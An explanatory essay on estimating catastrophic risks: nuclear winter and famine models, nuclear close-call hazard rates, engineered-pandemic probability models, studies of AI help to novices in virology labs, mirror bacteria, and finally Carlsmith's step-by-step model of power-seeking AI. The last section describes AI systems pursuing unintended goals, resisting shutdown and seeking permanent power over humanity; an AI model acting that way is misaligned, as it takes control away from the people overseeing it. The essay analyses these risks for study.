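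Turco and his colleagues used a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air, and made a simple allowance for the warmth of the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model, found much milder cooling, and wrote of a nuclear "fall". The National Academies had already published an assessment in 1985, and had to use volcanic eruptions and meteor impacts as partial stand-ins for a war. Their main scenario produced 180 Tg of smoke, with a plausible range of 20 to 650 Tg. The estimated cooling was 10 to 20 °C. Turco's *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (1986) surveyed the studies that had appeared since late 1984.

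Other critics objected to how the scientists had presented their case. Sagan had written that apocalyptic predictions need a higher standard of evidence than other claims. Seitz (2016), a long-standing opponent, argues in the polemic *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* that Sagan and his co-authors never met that standard. Another early critic, in an account published by the Independent Institute, calls the hypothesis "politics disguised as science" and points to the Kuwait oil fires of 1991, whose smoke rained out after a few days.

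The Kuwait oil fires provide good evidence about smoke that stays low, but little about smoke that starts higher up, where sunlight can heat the dark particles and the warmed air carries them upwards. Satellites have since recorded this self-lofting. According to the National Academies, smoke from the Australian wildfires of 2019–20 climbed from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020. The main scientific dispute is now whether smoke from a burning city would get high enough for this to happen.

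### A smaller war and a longer winter

Climate modellers did little work on the subject after 1990. Toon, by then at the University of Colorado, and Alan Robock of Rutgers University returned to it in 2007 with better models. They simulated a much smaller war, in which two countries each explode 50 Hiroshima-sized (15-kiloton) bombs over the other's most crowded cities.

Toon and his colleagues estimated the soot by multiplying a few quantities. They assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, and that cities contain about 11 tonnes of fuel per inhabitant. If 20,000 people live in each square kilometre, the area burned by one bomb holds 260,000 people and about 2.9 million tonnes of fuel. If 2% of that fuel becomes soot and rain removes a fifth of the soot as it rises, about 46,000 tonnes remain. A hundred such fires would produce 4.6 million tonnes (4.6 Tg).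 Halving the burned area, the population density, the fuel per person or the share of fuel that becomes soot would halve this total.

Robock and his colleagues used a climate model to simulate the effects of 5 Tg of soot in the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere. In the simulation, sunlight at the surface fell by 15 watts per square metre, the world cooled by an average of 1.25 °C and precipitation fell by about a tenth. The cooling lasted roughly ten years, whereas the 1983 paper had predicted weeks of darkness.

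A rough calculation supports the estimated dimming. Spread evenly around the Earth, 5 Tg of soot comes to about a hundredth of a gram per square metre. If each gram absorbs the light falling on about 7 square metres, the optical depth is 0.07 and the soot blocks about 7% of sunlight. For 150 Tg, the optical depth is 2.1 and the soot blocks 87%.

### From soot to starvation

The best-known estimate of the deaths comes from Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers, and her colleagues, published in *Nature Food* in August 2022. They modelled six wars, five between India and Pakistan and one between Russia and the United States and its allies (Common Dreams, 2022). According to Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*, the India–Pakistan wars put 5 to 47 Tg of soot into the atmosphere, depending on the number of warheads and the cities destroyed, and the US–Russia war put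 in 150 Tg. Surface temperatures fell by 1 to 16 °C.

The team fed these changes in climate into models of crops and fisheries, then used data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization to work out how many calories each country would have left.

| War | Soot | Fall in world calorie production |
|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, smallest | 5 Tg | 7% over the first five years |
| India–Pakistan, largest | 47 Tg | up to 50% |
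| US–Russia | 150 Tg | 90% after three to four years |

To estimate deaths from the calories available, the researchers had to make assumptions about what people would do. They assumed that international food trade would stop because governments would keep their harvests at home. They also assumed that people would waste less food and eat some of the crops now used for biofuel. They tried several options for livestock, from continuing to raise animals to giving people some or all of the animals' feed. The death toll is the number of people the remaining food cannot support. For example, if a country has enough food for 60% of its population and gives that 60% a survival ration, the other 40% starve.

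On this basis the team estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The first figure applies to the heavier India–Pakistan scenarios, though news reports often cite it for any war between the two countries.

Trade matters most in the smallest war. The world could make up a 7% fall in calories if countries shared food, because it feeds a much larger share of its crops to animals. If trade stopped, importing countries would go hungry while exporters had more than they needed. France would do relatively well in the milder scenarios because it would keep the food it now exports, and Australia would have enough even in the severe ones because wheat grows fairly well there in a cooler climate. After a 90% fall in calories, there would be too little food for everyone, however it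 was shared.

Xia acknowledges that the study simplifies a complex food system. Deepak Ray, a food-security researcher at the University of Minnesota, called the study a useful step but noted that it uses national crop totals, even though regions within a country grow different crops for different purposes. The model also omits changes that could lower or raise the death toll. Farmers might switch to hardier crops, or they might lose the fuel and fertiliser they need.

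The six scenarios have no probabilities attached. In 1986 an international assessment by the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE) distinguished worst-case analysis, risk analysis and analysis of the most probable outcome. A figure such as 5 billion is closer to a worst case, but is easily mistaken for the most probable outcome. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, a study of what survivors could eat, starts from 150 Tg and notes that this is only one possible outcome.

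### The dispute over fire

In 2018, Jon Reisner and his colleagues at Los Alamos challenged earlier estimates of the amount of soot. They studied a war like the one Toon had studied, but used a model that simulates the flames and the surrounding air together. They based the fuel on data for a generic American suburb. In their simulations, most of the soot stayed below 12 kilometres, which they took as roughly the highest altitude that weather systems reach. Only 0.20 to 0.24 Tg rose higher, or 4 to 5 percent of the 5 Tg in Robock's simulation, and they found no statistically significant effect on temperature, sunlight or rainfall.

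They also ran their climate model with the full 5 Tg of soot in the stratosphere. Temperatures fell by up to 2 °C and sunlight by up to 13 watts per square metre, close to what Robock had found. The two groups therefore broadly agree about the effects of a given quantity of high-altitude soot, but disagree about how much would reach the stratosphere.

In a comment published in 2019, Robock, Toon and a colleague objected that an American suburb holds far less fuel than the centre of an Indian or Pakistani city. The Los Alamos team defended its result in a reply. Both sides' estimates are open to question, because Toon's figure of 11 tonnes of fuel per person is an average applied to very different cities, and a suburb is a poor model for the most crowded districts of Karachi or Mumbai.

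In 2020, Benjamin Wagman and his colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, modelled the problem under a range of conditions. According to the National Academies' summary of their results, more fuel made the plume rise higher and stronger wind kept it lower. Fires whose smoke reached only 2 to 4 kilometres had a negligible effect on the climate, but the effect grew as more intense fires carried more smoke into the upper troposphere. Both earlier results are therefore possible, depending largely on how much there is to burn.

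Water vapour releases heat when it condenses in a rising plume, which can lift the smoke several kilometres higher. In the Livermore simulations, the plume was much lower when the air was dry. But the same water can also wash soot out before it reaches the stratosphere, and the Academies call this removal a major unknown.

Evidence from the few real cases is mixed. The firestorm after the 1943 bombing of Hamburg sent smoke an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres high. Hiroshima also had a firestorm, but the fire at Nagasaki covered only about a quarter as much area as Hiroshima's, perhaps because hills shielded part of the city and there was less to burn. Modern cities may burn differently from all three because building materials and fire standards have changed.

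The difference could determine whether a large war causes famine in countries that took no part in it. If the Los Alamos proportion held for the US–Russia war, 150 Tg would become about 7 Tg, only slightly more than in Xia's mildest scenario. There is no good reason to expect the same proportion for larger bombs and other cities, but the example shows how heavily the estimate of 5 billion deaths depends on assumptions about a kind of fire that nobody has observed.

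### What the National Academies concluded

In the defence authorisation act for 2021, the US Congress asked for an independent review of the environmental effects of nuclear war. The National Academies published it in June 2025. Their committee did no modelling of its own and gave no death toll. It also left out radiation and fallout, except where they alter other environmental processes.

The National Academies have more confidence in the climate models than in any other link in the chain from nuclear war to famine. Among the physical links, they consider fire and emissions the weakest. Researchers know little about the fuel in the world's cities, how rubble burns, or how much of the smoke would be black carbon, which absorbs sunlight strongly. The two ends of the chain are the most uncertain because they depend on human decisions. Physical models cannot predict which targets a government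 would choose or whether its neighbours would keep trading.

The committee proposed four wars for future studies, using 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It thought a country was more likely to fire about half its stockpile than all of it, and expected military planners to choose mostly targets outside cities. Both assumptions would reduce the soot compared with many earlier studies. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that, at the study's launch, the Academies advised researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes.

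Official studies may also have erred in the other direction. A chapter from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory argues that the physical consequences of nuclear war have tended to be underestimated, and that a full assessment of every effect will not be possible for the foreseeable future. Estimates that include only the effects researchers can model are therefore incomplete.

The Academies' main recommendation is a series of model intercomparison projects, in which several groups run their models with the same inputs and compare the results. Climate scientists already do this for global warming. For nuclear war, it would separate disagreements about the fire from disagreements about the climate, which the published studies often mix. In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly voted to create an independent panel of 21 scientists to review the effects of nuclear war and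 report in 2027.

### Close calls as data

None of these models gives the probability that a war will start. Researchers usually estimate that by counting the times a war nearly started and judging how likely each was to escalate. In *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, Alfano (2026) uses this method to ask how long a civilisation with nuclear weapons might last. A short lifespan is one possible reason why astronomers have found no other civilisations.

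His catalogue covers 1945 to 2020 and includes any incident in which nuclear forces went on heightened alert, an early-warning system falsely reported an attack, or a leader made an explicit nuclear threat in a crisis. Eight incidents qualify. Five arose from the Korean War, the Suez crisis, the Cuban missile crisis, the Yom Kippur War and Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983 that Soviet officials feared might be cover for an attack. Two were false alarms, one in the United States in 1979 and one in the Soviet Union in 1983. The last came in 1995, when Russia went on alert over a Norwegian research rocket.

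Seven of the eight took place during the 41 years from 1950 to 1991. If the record contains a share $\alpha$ of all the incidents that occurred, and each has a probability $p$ of escalating to a nuclear exchange, the annual hazard rate is

$$h=\frac{7}{41\,\alpha}\times p.$$

Alfano uses three sets of assumptions. In one, half the incidents are on record and each has a 1.1% chance of escalating, which implies that there was a close call about once every three years and that the hazard rate was 0.38% a year. The last column of the table is based on the rate staying constant for a century.

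| Assumptions | Share on record | Chance of escalation | Annual hazard | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 60% | 0.4% | 0.11% | 11% |
| Moderate | 50% | 1.1% | 0.38% | 31% |
| Pessimistic | 33% | 3% | 1.6% | 79% |

These rates apply to the Cold War, when both sides kept missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack. For the years since 1991, Alfano assumes a reduction that lowers the typical rate by a factor of three to ten. His abstract gives a range of 0.1% to 2% a year under high alert, but his conclusion gives 0.1% to 1%, which is too narrow to include his pessimistic case.

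The method is Bayesian, but the evidence has very little effect on the results, which Alfano calls "prior-dominated". One more incident in the catalogue would raise the Cold War rate by a seventh, while moving from the optimistic to the pessimistic chance of escalation raises it more than sevenfold. The uncertainty is also wider than parts of the article suggest. In the moderate scenario, the median survival time is 161 years, with a 90% interval from 11 to 2,181 years. That interval spans a factor of nearly 200, although Alfano describes the credible intervals in each scenario as spanning roughly a factor of ten.

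A simple test shows how much eight close calls can reveal about escalation. None of them led to nuclear war. If each had a one-in-three chance of doing so, the probability of eight safe endings would be

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^8\approx 4\%.$$

With a 10% chance of escalation, the probability of seeing no escalation on record would be 43%, and with a 1% chance it would be 92%. The record is therefore fairly strong evidence against a very high average chance of escalation, but it can hardly distinguish 10% from 1%, which is a tenfold difference in the annual hazard.

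Even this test wrongly treats the incidents as alike and independent. American leaders put the chance of war in the Cuban crisis at between a third and a half, whereas a false alarm usually has to get past several checks before anyone can act on it. The 1979 alarm and the two incidents of 1983 happened within four years, during one period of high tension, and a single crisis can contain several near misses. An unknown number of other cases remain secret. The catalogue has no qualifying incidents after 1995, which may be because arrangements became safer or because archives remain closed, and it ends before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

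Alfano adds that observation selection may hide the true danger. This bias is weaker for nuclear war than for a collider disaster, because a nuclear war in 1962 would probably have left survivors to study it. The absence of a nuclear war is therefore weak evidence that the risk is lower.

Some published probabilities of nuclear war are also annual rates averaged over long stretches of peace, while others are the chance of war during a severe crisis. If a crisis occurs once in 50 years and has a 10% chance of leading to war, the annual rate is 0.2%, so two estimates can differ by a factor of fifty and still be consistent.

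### From billions dead to extinction

Alfano compares his rates of nuclear war with rates of roughly 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 a year for large asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, and concludes that nuclear hazards are far greater. But the risk of extinction from nuclear war also depends on the chance that such a war would kill everyone. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, his moderate rate would imply an extinction risk of about 1 in 270,000 a year, which is below Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper bound of 1 in 87,000 for natural causes.

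The famine models don't estimate the chance of human extinction, but their results suggest that some people would survive. More than 5 billion deaths in a world of 8 billion would leave up to 3 billion people alive. If 99% of those 3 billion also died, 30 million would remain, many more than lived on Earth for most of human history. Survivors would be spread across very different places, some in the southern hemisphere and far from likely targets. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could feed itself with frost-resistant crops if all its trade stopped. Studies of "resilient foods" look for diets that people could produce with little sunlight. The soot would also clear within about a decade, so the loss of normal harvests would be temporary.

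None of this rules out extinction. Xia's model covers the food supply but not what epidemics, further wars or the loss of industry would do to the survivors, and the Academies' review excludes fallout. Most researchers who connect nuclear war with extinction think it could happen if a weakened population failed to cope with a second disaster. RAND treats nuclear war as one possible route in its test of whether AI could kill everyone.

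Alfano distinguishes human extinction, the collapse of civilisation, and the loss of technology that distant astronomers could detect. His survival times measure how long a civilisation keeps such technology, and they assume that a nuclear war would almost certainly cause its loss. If the chance of that loss were one half, the median survival time would double. He does not try to estimate the chance, because our civilisation, the only one observed, has never fought such a war.

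## Three models of an engineered pandemic

States used or may have used biological weapons 18 times between 1915 and 2000. In the deadliest case, a Japanese attack in China started a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. A pathogen that threatened all of humanity would be far deadlier than anything in this record, and researchers have no chain of physical models for it like the one that links nuclear warheads to famine. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) therefore estimated the risk in three ways. They described the results as first guesses, useful for comparing orders of magnitude but not for measuring the true risk. They then asked whether reducing such a risk would be worth the money.

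### A survey, a laboratory leak and a power law

The first estimate comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. Over a century, 2% amounts to about 0.02% a year. Participants estimated extinction risk directly, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered their answers subjective and unreliable. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both experts and superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament thought biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

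The second estimate starts from laboratory accidents. Some researchers deliberately make pathogens more transmissible or more harmful in order to study them, and one of these could escape. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, put the chance that an accident in American research of this kind would start a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, which Gryphon had judged about as serious as accidents. They then multiplied by four, on the assumption that a quarter of the world's research takes place in the United States. That gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. Finally, they assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would end in existential catastrophe:

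$$(2\times10^{-5}\ \text{to}\ 10^{-3})\times2\times4\times10^{-4}=1.6\times10^{-8}\ \text{to}\ 8\times10^{-7}.$$

They admitted that the last factor, which lowers the answer by a factor of 10,000, was "somewhat arbitrary". It also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation, so the answer covers more than extinction. Researchers also dispute the accident rate, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures differ from Fouchier's.

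The third estimate extends a power law fitted to past attacks and wars. If the probability that an attack kills at least $x$ people is $x^{-a}$, each tenfold increase in deaths divides the probability by $10^a$. Millett and Snyder-Beattie took a value of 0.5 for $a$ from earlier work on biological and chemical terrorism, which makes an attack about three times rarer for every tenfold increase in deaths. They assumed one attack a year and supposed that a tenth of those that killed more than 5 billion people would lead to extinction, for example because society broke down:

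$$1\times(5\times10^{9})^{-0.5}\times0.1\approx1.4\times10^{-6}.$$

For war they used an exponent of 0.41 and data on 97 wars between 1820 and 1997, when a new war began about every two years. On these figures, roughly 1 in 10,000 wars would kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed that biological weapons would be responsible in a tenth of those cases, and that a tenth of those would end in extinction:

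$$0.5\times(5\times10^{9})^{-0.41}\times0.1\times0.1\approx5\times10^{-7}.$$

| Method | Annual probability | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | $2\times10^{-4}$ | 1 in 5,000 |
| Laboratory research | $1.6\times10^{-8}$ to $8\times10^{-7}$ | 1 in 62 million to 1 in 1.2 million |
| Power law, terrorism | $1.4\times10^{-6}$ | 1 in 700,000 |
| Power law, war | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 1 in 2 million |

The survey figure is more than 100 times the highest calculated figure and about 12,500 times the lowest, partly because the survey covered every way an engineered pathogen might cause extinction, while each calculation covers only one. But even added together, the highest figures for laboratories, terrorism and war come to about one seventy-fifth of the survey figure. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their calculations conservative because they rely on past data and so leave out what they regard as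 the main source of future risk, technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons. Survey respondents could take that technology into account, though nobody knows how well they did so.

### Beyond the largest attack

The power-law estimate is fragile because it depends on events more than 100,000 times deadlier than any biological attack on record. Suppose an analyst fits a power law to 25 deadly attacks, the worst of which killed about a thousand people, and finds that an exponent of 0.5 fits best. With so few attacks, the standard error of the exponent is about 0.1, so the data are compatible with exponents from roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

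| Exponent | Expected attacks, out of 25, that kill at least 100 | Chance that an attack kills at least 5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 1 in 810 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 in 71,000 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 1 in 6.2 million |

Among attacks of the size on the list, one exponent predicts a single attack that kills at least 100 people, another predicts two or three, and the third predicts about six. Chance alone could produce differences this large. At 5 billion deaths, the highest prediction is more than 7,000 times the lowest. The example also assumes that the same law holds from a thousand deaths to 5 billion, which no data can confirm.

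The choice of which attacks to include matters even more. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied terrorist attacks of every kind since 1968 and found an exponent for deaths equivalent to 1.38 in the formula above. Using 1.38 instead of 0.5 would lower the terrorism estimate by a factor of more than 100 million. Biological attacks may well have a heavier tail than bombings, because diseases spread, but there have been far too few deadly biological attacks to establish this.

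Deaths from terrorist attacks may not follow a power law. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, fitted three distributions to 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. A power law fitted the largest attacks, but so did two distributions whose tails eventually fall faster, and a statistical test could not establish which fitted best. The estimated probability of at least one attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 during those forty years ranged from 11% to 35%. They had excluded that attack from the data, so they were extrapolating to an event about six times as deadly as the next largest. Their forecasts of the probability of another attack on that scale between 2012 and 2021 ranged from 4% to 94%. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) attributes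 most of that spread to uncertainty about how many attacks would occur that decade.

Beard and colleagues cite another researcher who assumed that deaths from influenza pandemics follow an exponential distribution, which makes extreme events much rarer than a power law does. The argument for a power law is that Clauset and his co-authors found the same pattern in terrorism across rich and poor countries, different weapons and four decades of political change. That is a good reason to expect attacks somewhat larger than any so far, but not to extrapolate to 5 billion deaths.

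The assumed frequency of attacks is also too high, because the formula describes only attacks that kill at least one person. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack a year, which agrees with a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Only one of those incidents, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed anyone. Counting only deadly attacks would reduce the terrorism estimate by a factor of about forty.

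### Could a disease kill everyone?

Each calculation ends with a guess about how often an enormous pandemic would lead to extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list several good biological reasons to think it rarely would. To cause extinction, the disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and get past detection, treatment and other countermeasures. Evolution may also favor less lethal strains, because a pathogen that kills its hosts quickly has less time to spread.

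They reply that disease has helped wipe out other species, mostly amphibians but also a rat on Christmas Island. Several Native American peoples lost between 86% and 98% of their populations after European diseases arrived, often several at once. No known disease is at once extremely lethal, highly transmissible, resistant to treatment and able to reach everyone, but each of these properties exists in nature. Rabies kills almost everyone who goes untreated, and chickenpox can infect more than 95% of a population. Biotechnology might combine these properties in a way that natural evolution is unlikely to.

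These examples also fall well short of what human extinction would require. If 98% of today's population died, about 160 million people would remain. A disease that infected 95% of humanity and killed everyone it infected would leave about 400 million. Unlike frogs and rats, people can also avoid one another, close borders and develop vaccines, and some island countries shut themselves off early in the Covid-19 pandemic. An attacker might try to get around these defences with a disease that spread unnoticed or with several pathogens at once, but that would take more skill and planning than a single release.

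Researchers also consider who would carry out such an attack. States have had the resources, and the Soviet Union worked on making pathogens deadlier and harder to treat, but there is no evidence that any state tried to build a weapon capable of causing extinction. Such a weapon would endanger the state's own population. Millett and Snyder-Beattie reply that deterrence could still give states a reason to build one, particularly if the treaty banning biological weapons broke down. They say the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to cause extinction but lacked the ability. Groups with that motive have so far lacked the means, but this may change as biotechnology becomes cheaper and easier to use.

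### The price of a year of life

To compare extinction with smaller risks, Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculated what it would cost to save one year of life. They divided the cost of a safety programme by the number of life-years it could be expected to save:

$$\text{cost per life-year}=\frac{C}{N\times L\times R}.$$

Here $C$ is the cost, $N$ the expected number of events in a century, $L$ the life-years lost in each, and $R$ the share of the risk that the programme removes. Their example programme would bring the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. They used World Bank estimates to put its cost at about $250 billion over a century. They assumed that it would reduce the toll of ordinary biological attacks by 20% but the risk of extinction by only 1%, because anyone trying to cause extinction would probably design a pathogen to overcome medical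 defences. They counted each death in an ordinary attack as 50 lost life-years.

| Risk | Expected events in a century | Loss per event | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor attack | 100 | 1–10 lives | $25 million–$250 million |
| Larger attack | 10 | 100–1,000 lives | $2.5 million–$25 million |
| Disaster | 1 | 10,000–100,000 lives | $250,000–$2.5 million |
| Extinction, survey | 0.0005–0.02 | $10^{16}$ life-years | $0.125–$5 |
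| Extinction, laboratory research | $1.6\times10^{-6}$–$8\times10^{-5}$ | $10^{16}$ life-years | $31–$1,600 |
| Extinction, power law | $5\times10^{-5}$–$1.4\times10^{-4}$ | $10^{16}$ life-years | $18–$50 |

With the survey's 2%, for example, the programme would save an expected $0.02\times10^{16}\times0.01=2\times10^{12}$ life-years, at 12.5 cents each. The lower figure in that row, 0.0005, is the same as the survey's answer for natural pandemics. Even on the least favourable estimate, preventing extinction is more than 100 times as cost-effective as preventing disasters.

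This result depends on counting the lives of future generations. The figure of $10^{16}$ life-years assumes that 10 billion people would otherwise be alive at any time for about 1.6 million years, roughly as long as *Homo erectus* lasted. Millett and Snyder-Beattie therefore repeated the calculation with a discount rate, which gives less weight to costs and benefits the further off they are. At 5% a year, the survey model gives a cost of $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year, below the $100,000 that rich countries usually consider reasonable for healthcare. But the cost rises to $190,000 to $500,000 under the power-law model and $330,000 to $16 million under the laboratory model.

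For someone who discounts the distant future, the best policy depends on the choice of model. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the break-even point at an extinction risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year. The survey estimate is twice that, but the highest calculated estimate is only about one-seventieth of the break-even point. They accept that healthcare would be better value on the calculated figures, but maintain that preventing extinction would still be better value than preventing small attacks. At the bottom of the laboratory range even this looks doubtful, because $16 million is well above the table's figures for a disaster. Their first recommendation was to fund research into the risk before committing large sums to reducing it.

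### What AI adds, according to forecasters

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might change the danger. The outcome they considered, a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people, is much less severe than extinction. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's estimates.

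| Condition | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The 0.3% estimate falls within the 0.016% to 0.8% range in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's laboratory model, although that range is for a global pandemic. An increase from 0.3% to 1.5% would be very serious for public health, but it is small compared with the uncertainty about extinction, since the probability that a pandemic leads to extinction, just one part of the calculation, is a guess of 1 in 10,000.

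Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Later that year, the institute asked another 77 superforecasters and specialists about a slightly broader endpoint, and their median estimate was again 0.3%, not 1.5%. The comparison is loose because the two groups were different, but it suggests that people do not necessarily revise an estimate as they said they would when the condition comes true.

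*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses a simple model, historical cases and expert judgement to turn the results of AI tests into estimates of risk. Its abstract gives a scenario in which AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and a study of the other steps in an attack also finds a significant effect. In that scenario, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The abstract equates this increase with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of roughly 2 million deaths per epidemic.

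### Novices at the bench

Answering questions about virology is easier than doing the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. All could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with the safety filters switched off. These included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 added in August.

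The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). This difference means very little, since one more success in the AI group would have almost erased it. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

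The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. At the success rates they observed, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models did not give a very large benefit, but weak evidence that they gave no benefit at all.

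Participants may have had an easier task than a real attacker, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But the trial may understate the danger in other ways. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, since skilled users or specialised tools might get more out of the same models. The companies have since released much more capable models, whose effect the trial did not measure.

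Forecasters in the earlier study had underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test, but the institute's second panel overestimated how much AI would help people with lab work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the panel's median forecast was a 27% success rate with AI and 12% without it. Virologists were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, at 16% and 8%.

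After seeing the results, 65 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The panel had also estimated in advance the outbreak risk given a more worrying result, in which 25% succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. The median estimate for that case was 0.7%.

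### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, a biological hazard with no record of accidents or attacks to extrapolate from. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same forms, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. Nobody has made one, and the scientists thought doing so was probably at least a decade away, but they called for a halt to research aimed at creating one.

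They argue that immune systems, which recognise and destroy bacteria using molecules that fit particular shapes, might not work against mirror-image bacteria. The viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check would have the same difficulty. A mirror bacterium that could survive outside the laboratory might therefore spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Some of the usual reasons for expecting survivors would then be weaker, because few people might have natural resistance and isolation would offer less protection against something living in the soil and water.

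The most obvious objection is that a mirror bacterium might starve, because it could not use many of the nutrients that ordinary life provides. The scientists replied that some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form and might be enough. Cosmic rays provide a natural experiment that helps settle whether colliders are safe, but there is none for mirror bacteria because no mirror organisms are known.

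The scientists did not give a probability, and any figure would be little more than opinion. They could still recommend a halt because they saw little to lose. Work on individual mirror-image molecules, some of which may be useful as medicines, could continue. Baum makes a similar argument about precautions that have no drawback. If mirror bacteria promised large benefits, the decision would be much harder, because someone would have to weigh them against a risk that nobody knows how to quantify.

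## Step-by-step probability models of an AI catastrophe

No AI system has ever caused a global catastrophe, so researchers can't extrapolate from past cases the way they do for wars and terrorist attacks. They can instead split the outcome into steps and estimate the probability of each, which makes a conjunctive model. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) presents the most widely discussed example. Carlsmith was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on existential risk. In the post announcing the report, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he described its conclusions as his own rough and unstable views, not the organisation's.

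Carlsmith is worried about AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. More money, computing power or influence would help with almost any goal, and a system cannot pursue its goal if people have switched it off. A capable enough system might therefore try to gain power over people and keep it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the clean-up.

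### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns AI systems, called advanced agents in the table, that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; they make plans and carry them out; and they understand reasonably well what they would gain from having power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

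| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced agents | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Agents that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed agents seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
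| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is

$$0.65\times0.80\times0.40\times0.65\times0.40\times0.95\approx0.051,$$

which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, though the report still prints the original six inputs.

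He gave reasons to believe and to doubt each premise. Premise 2 could fail if collections of specialised programs, none of them agents, turn out to do most useful work. On premise 3, he noted that developers select AI systems for measured behaviour and do not directly control or understand the systems' objectives. But he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a great deal.

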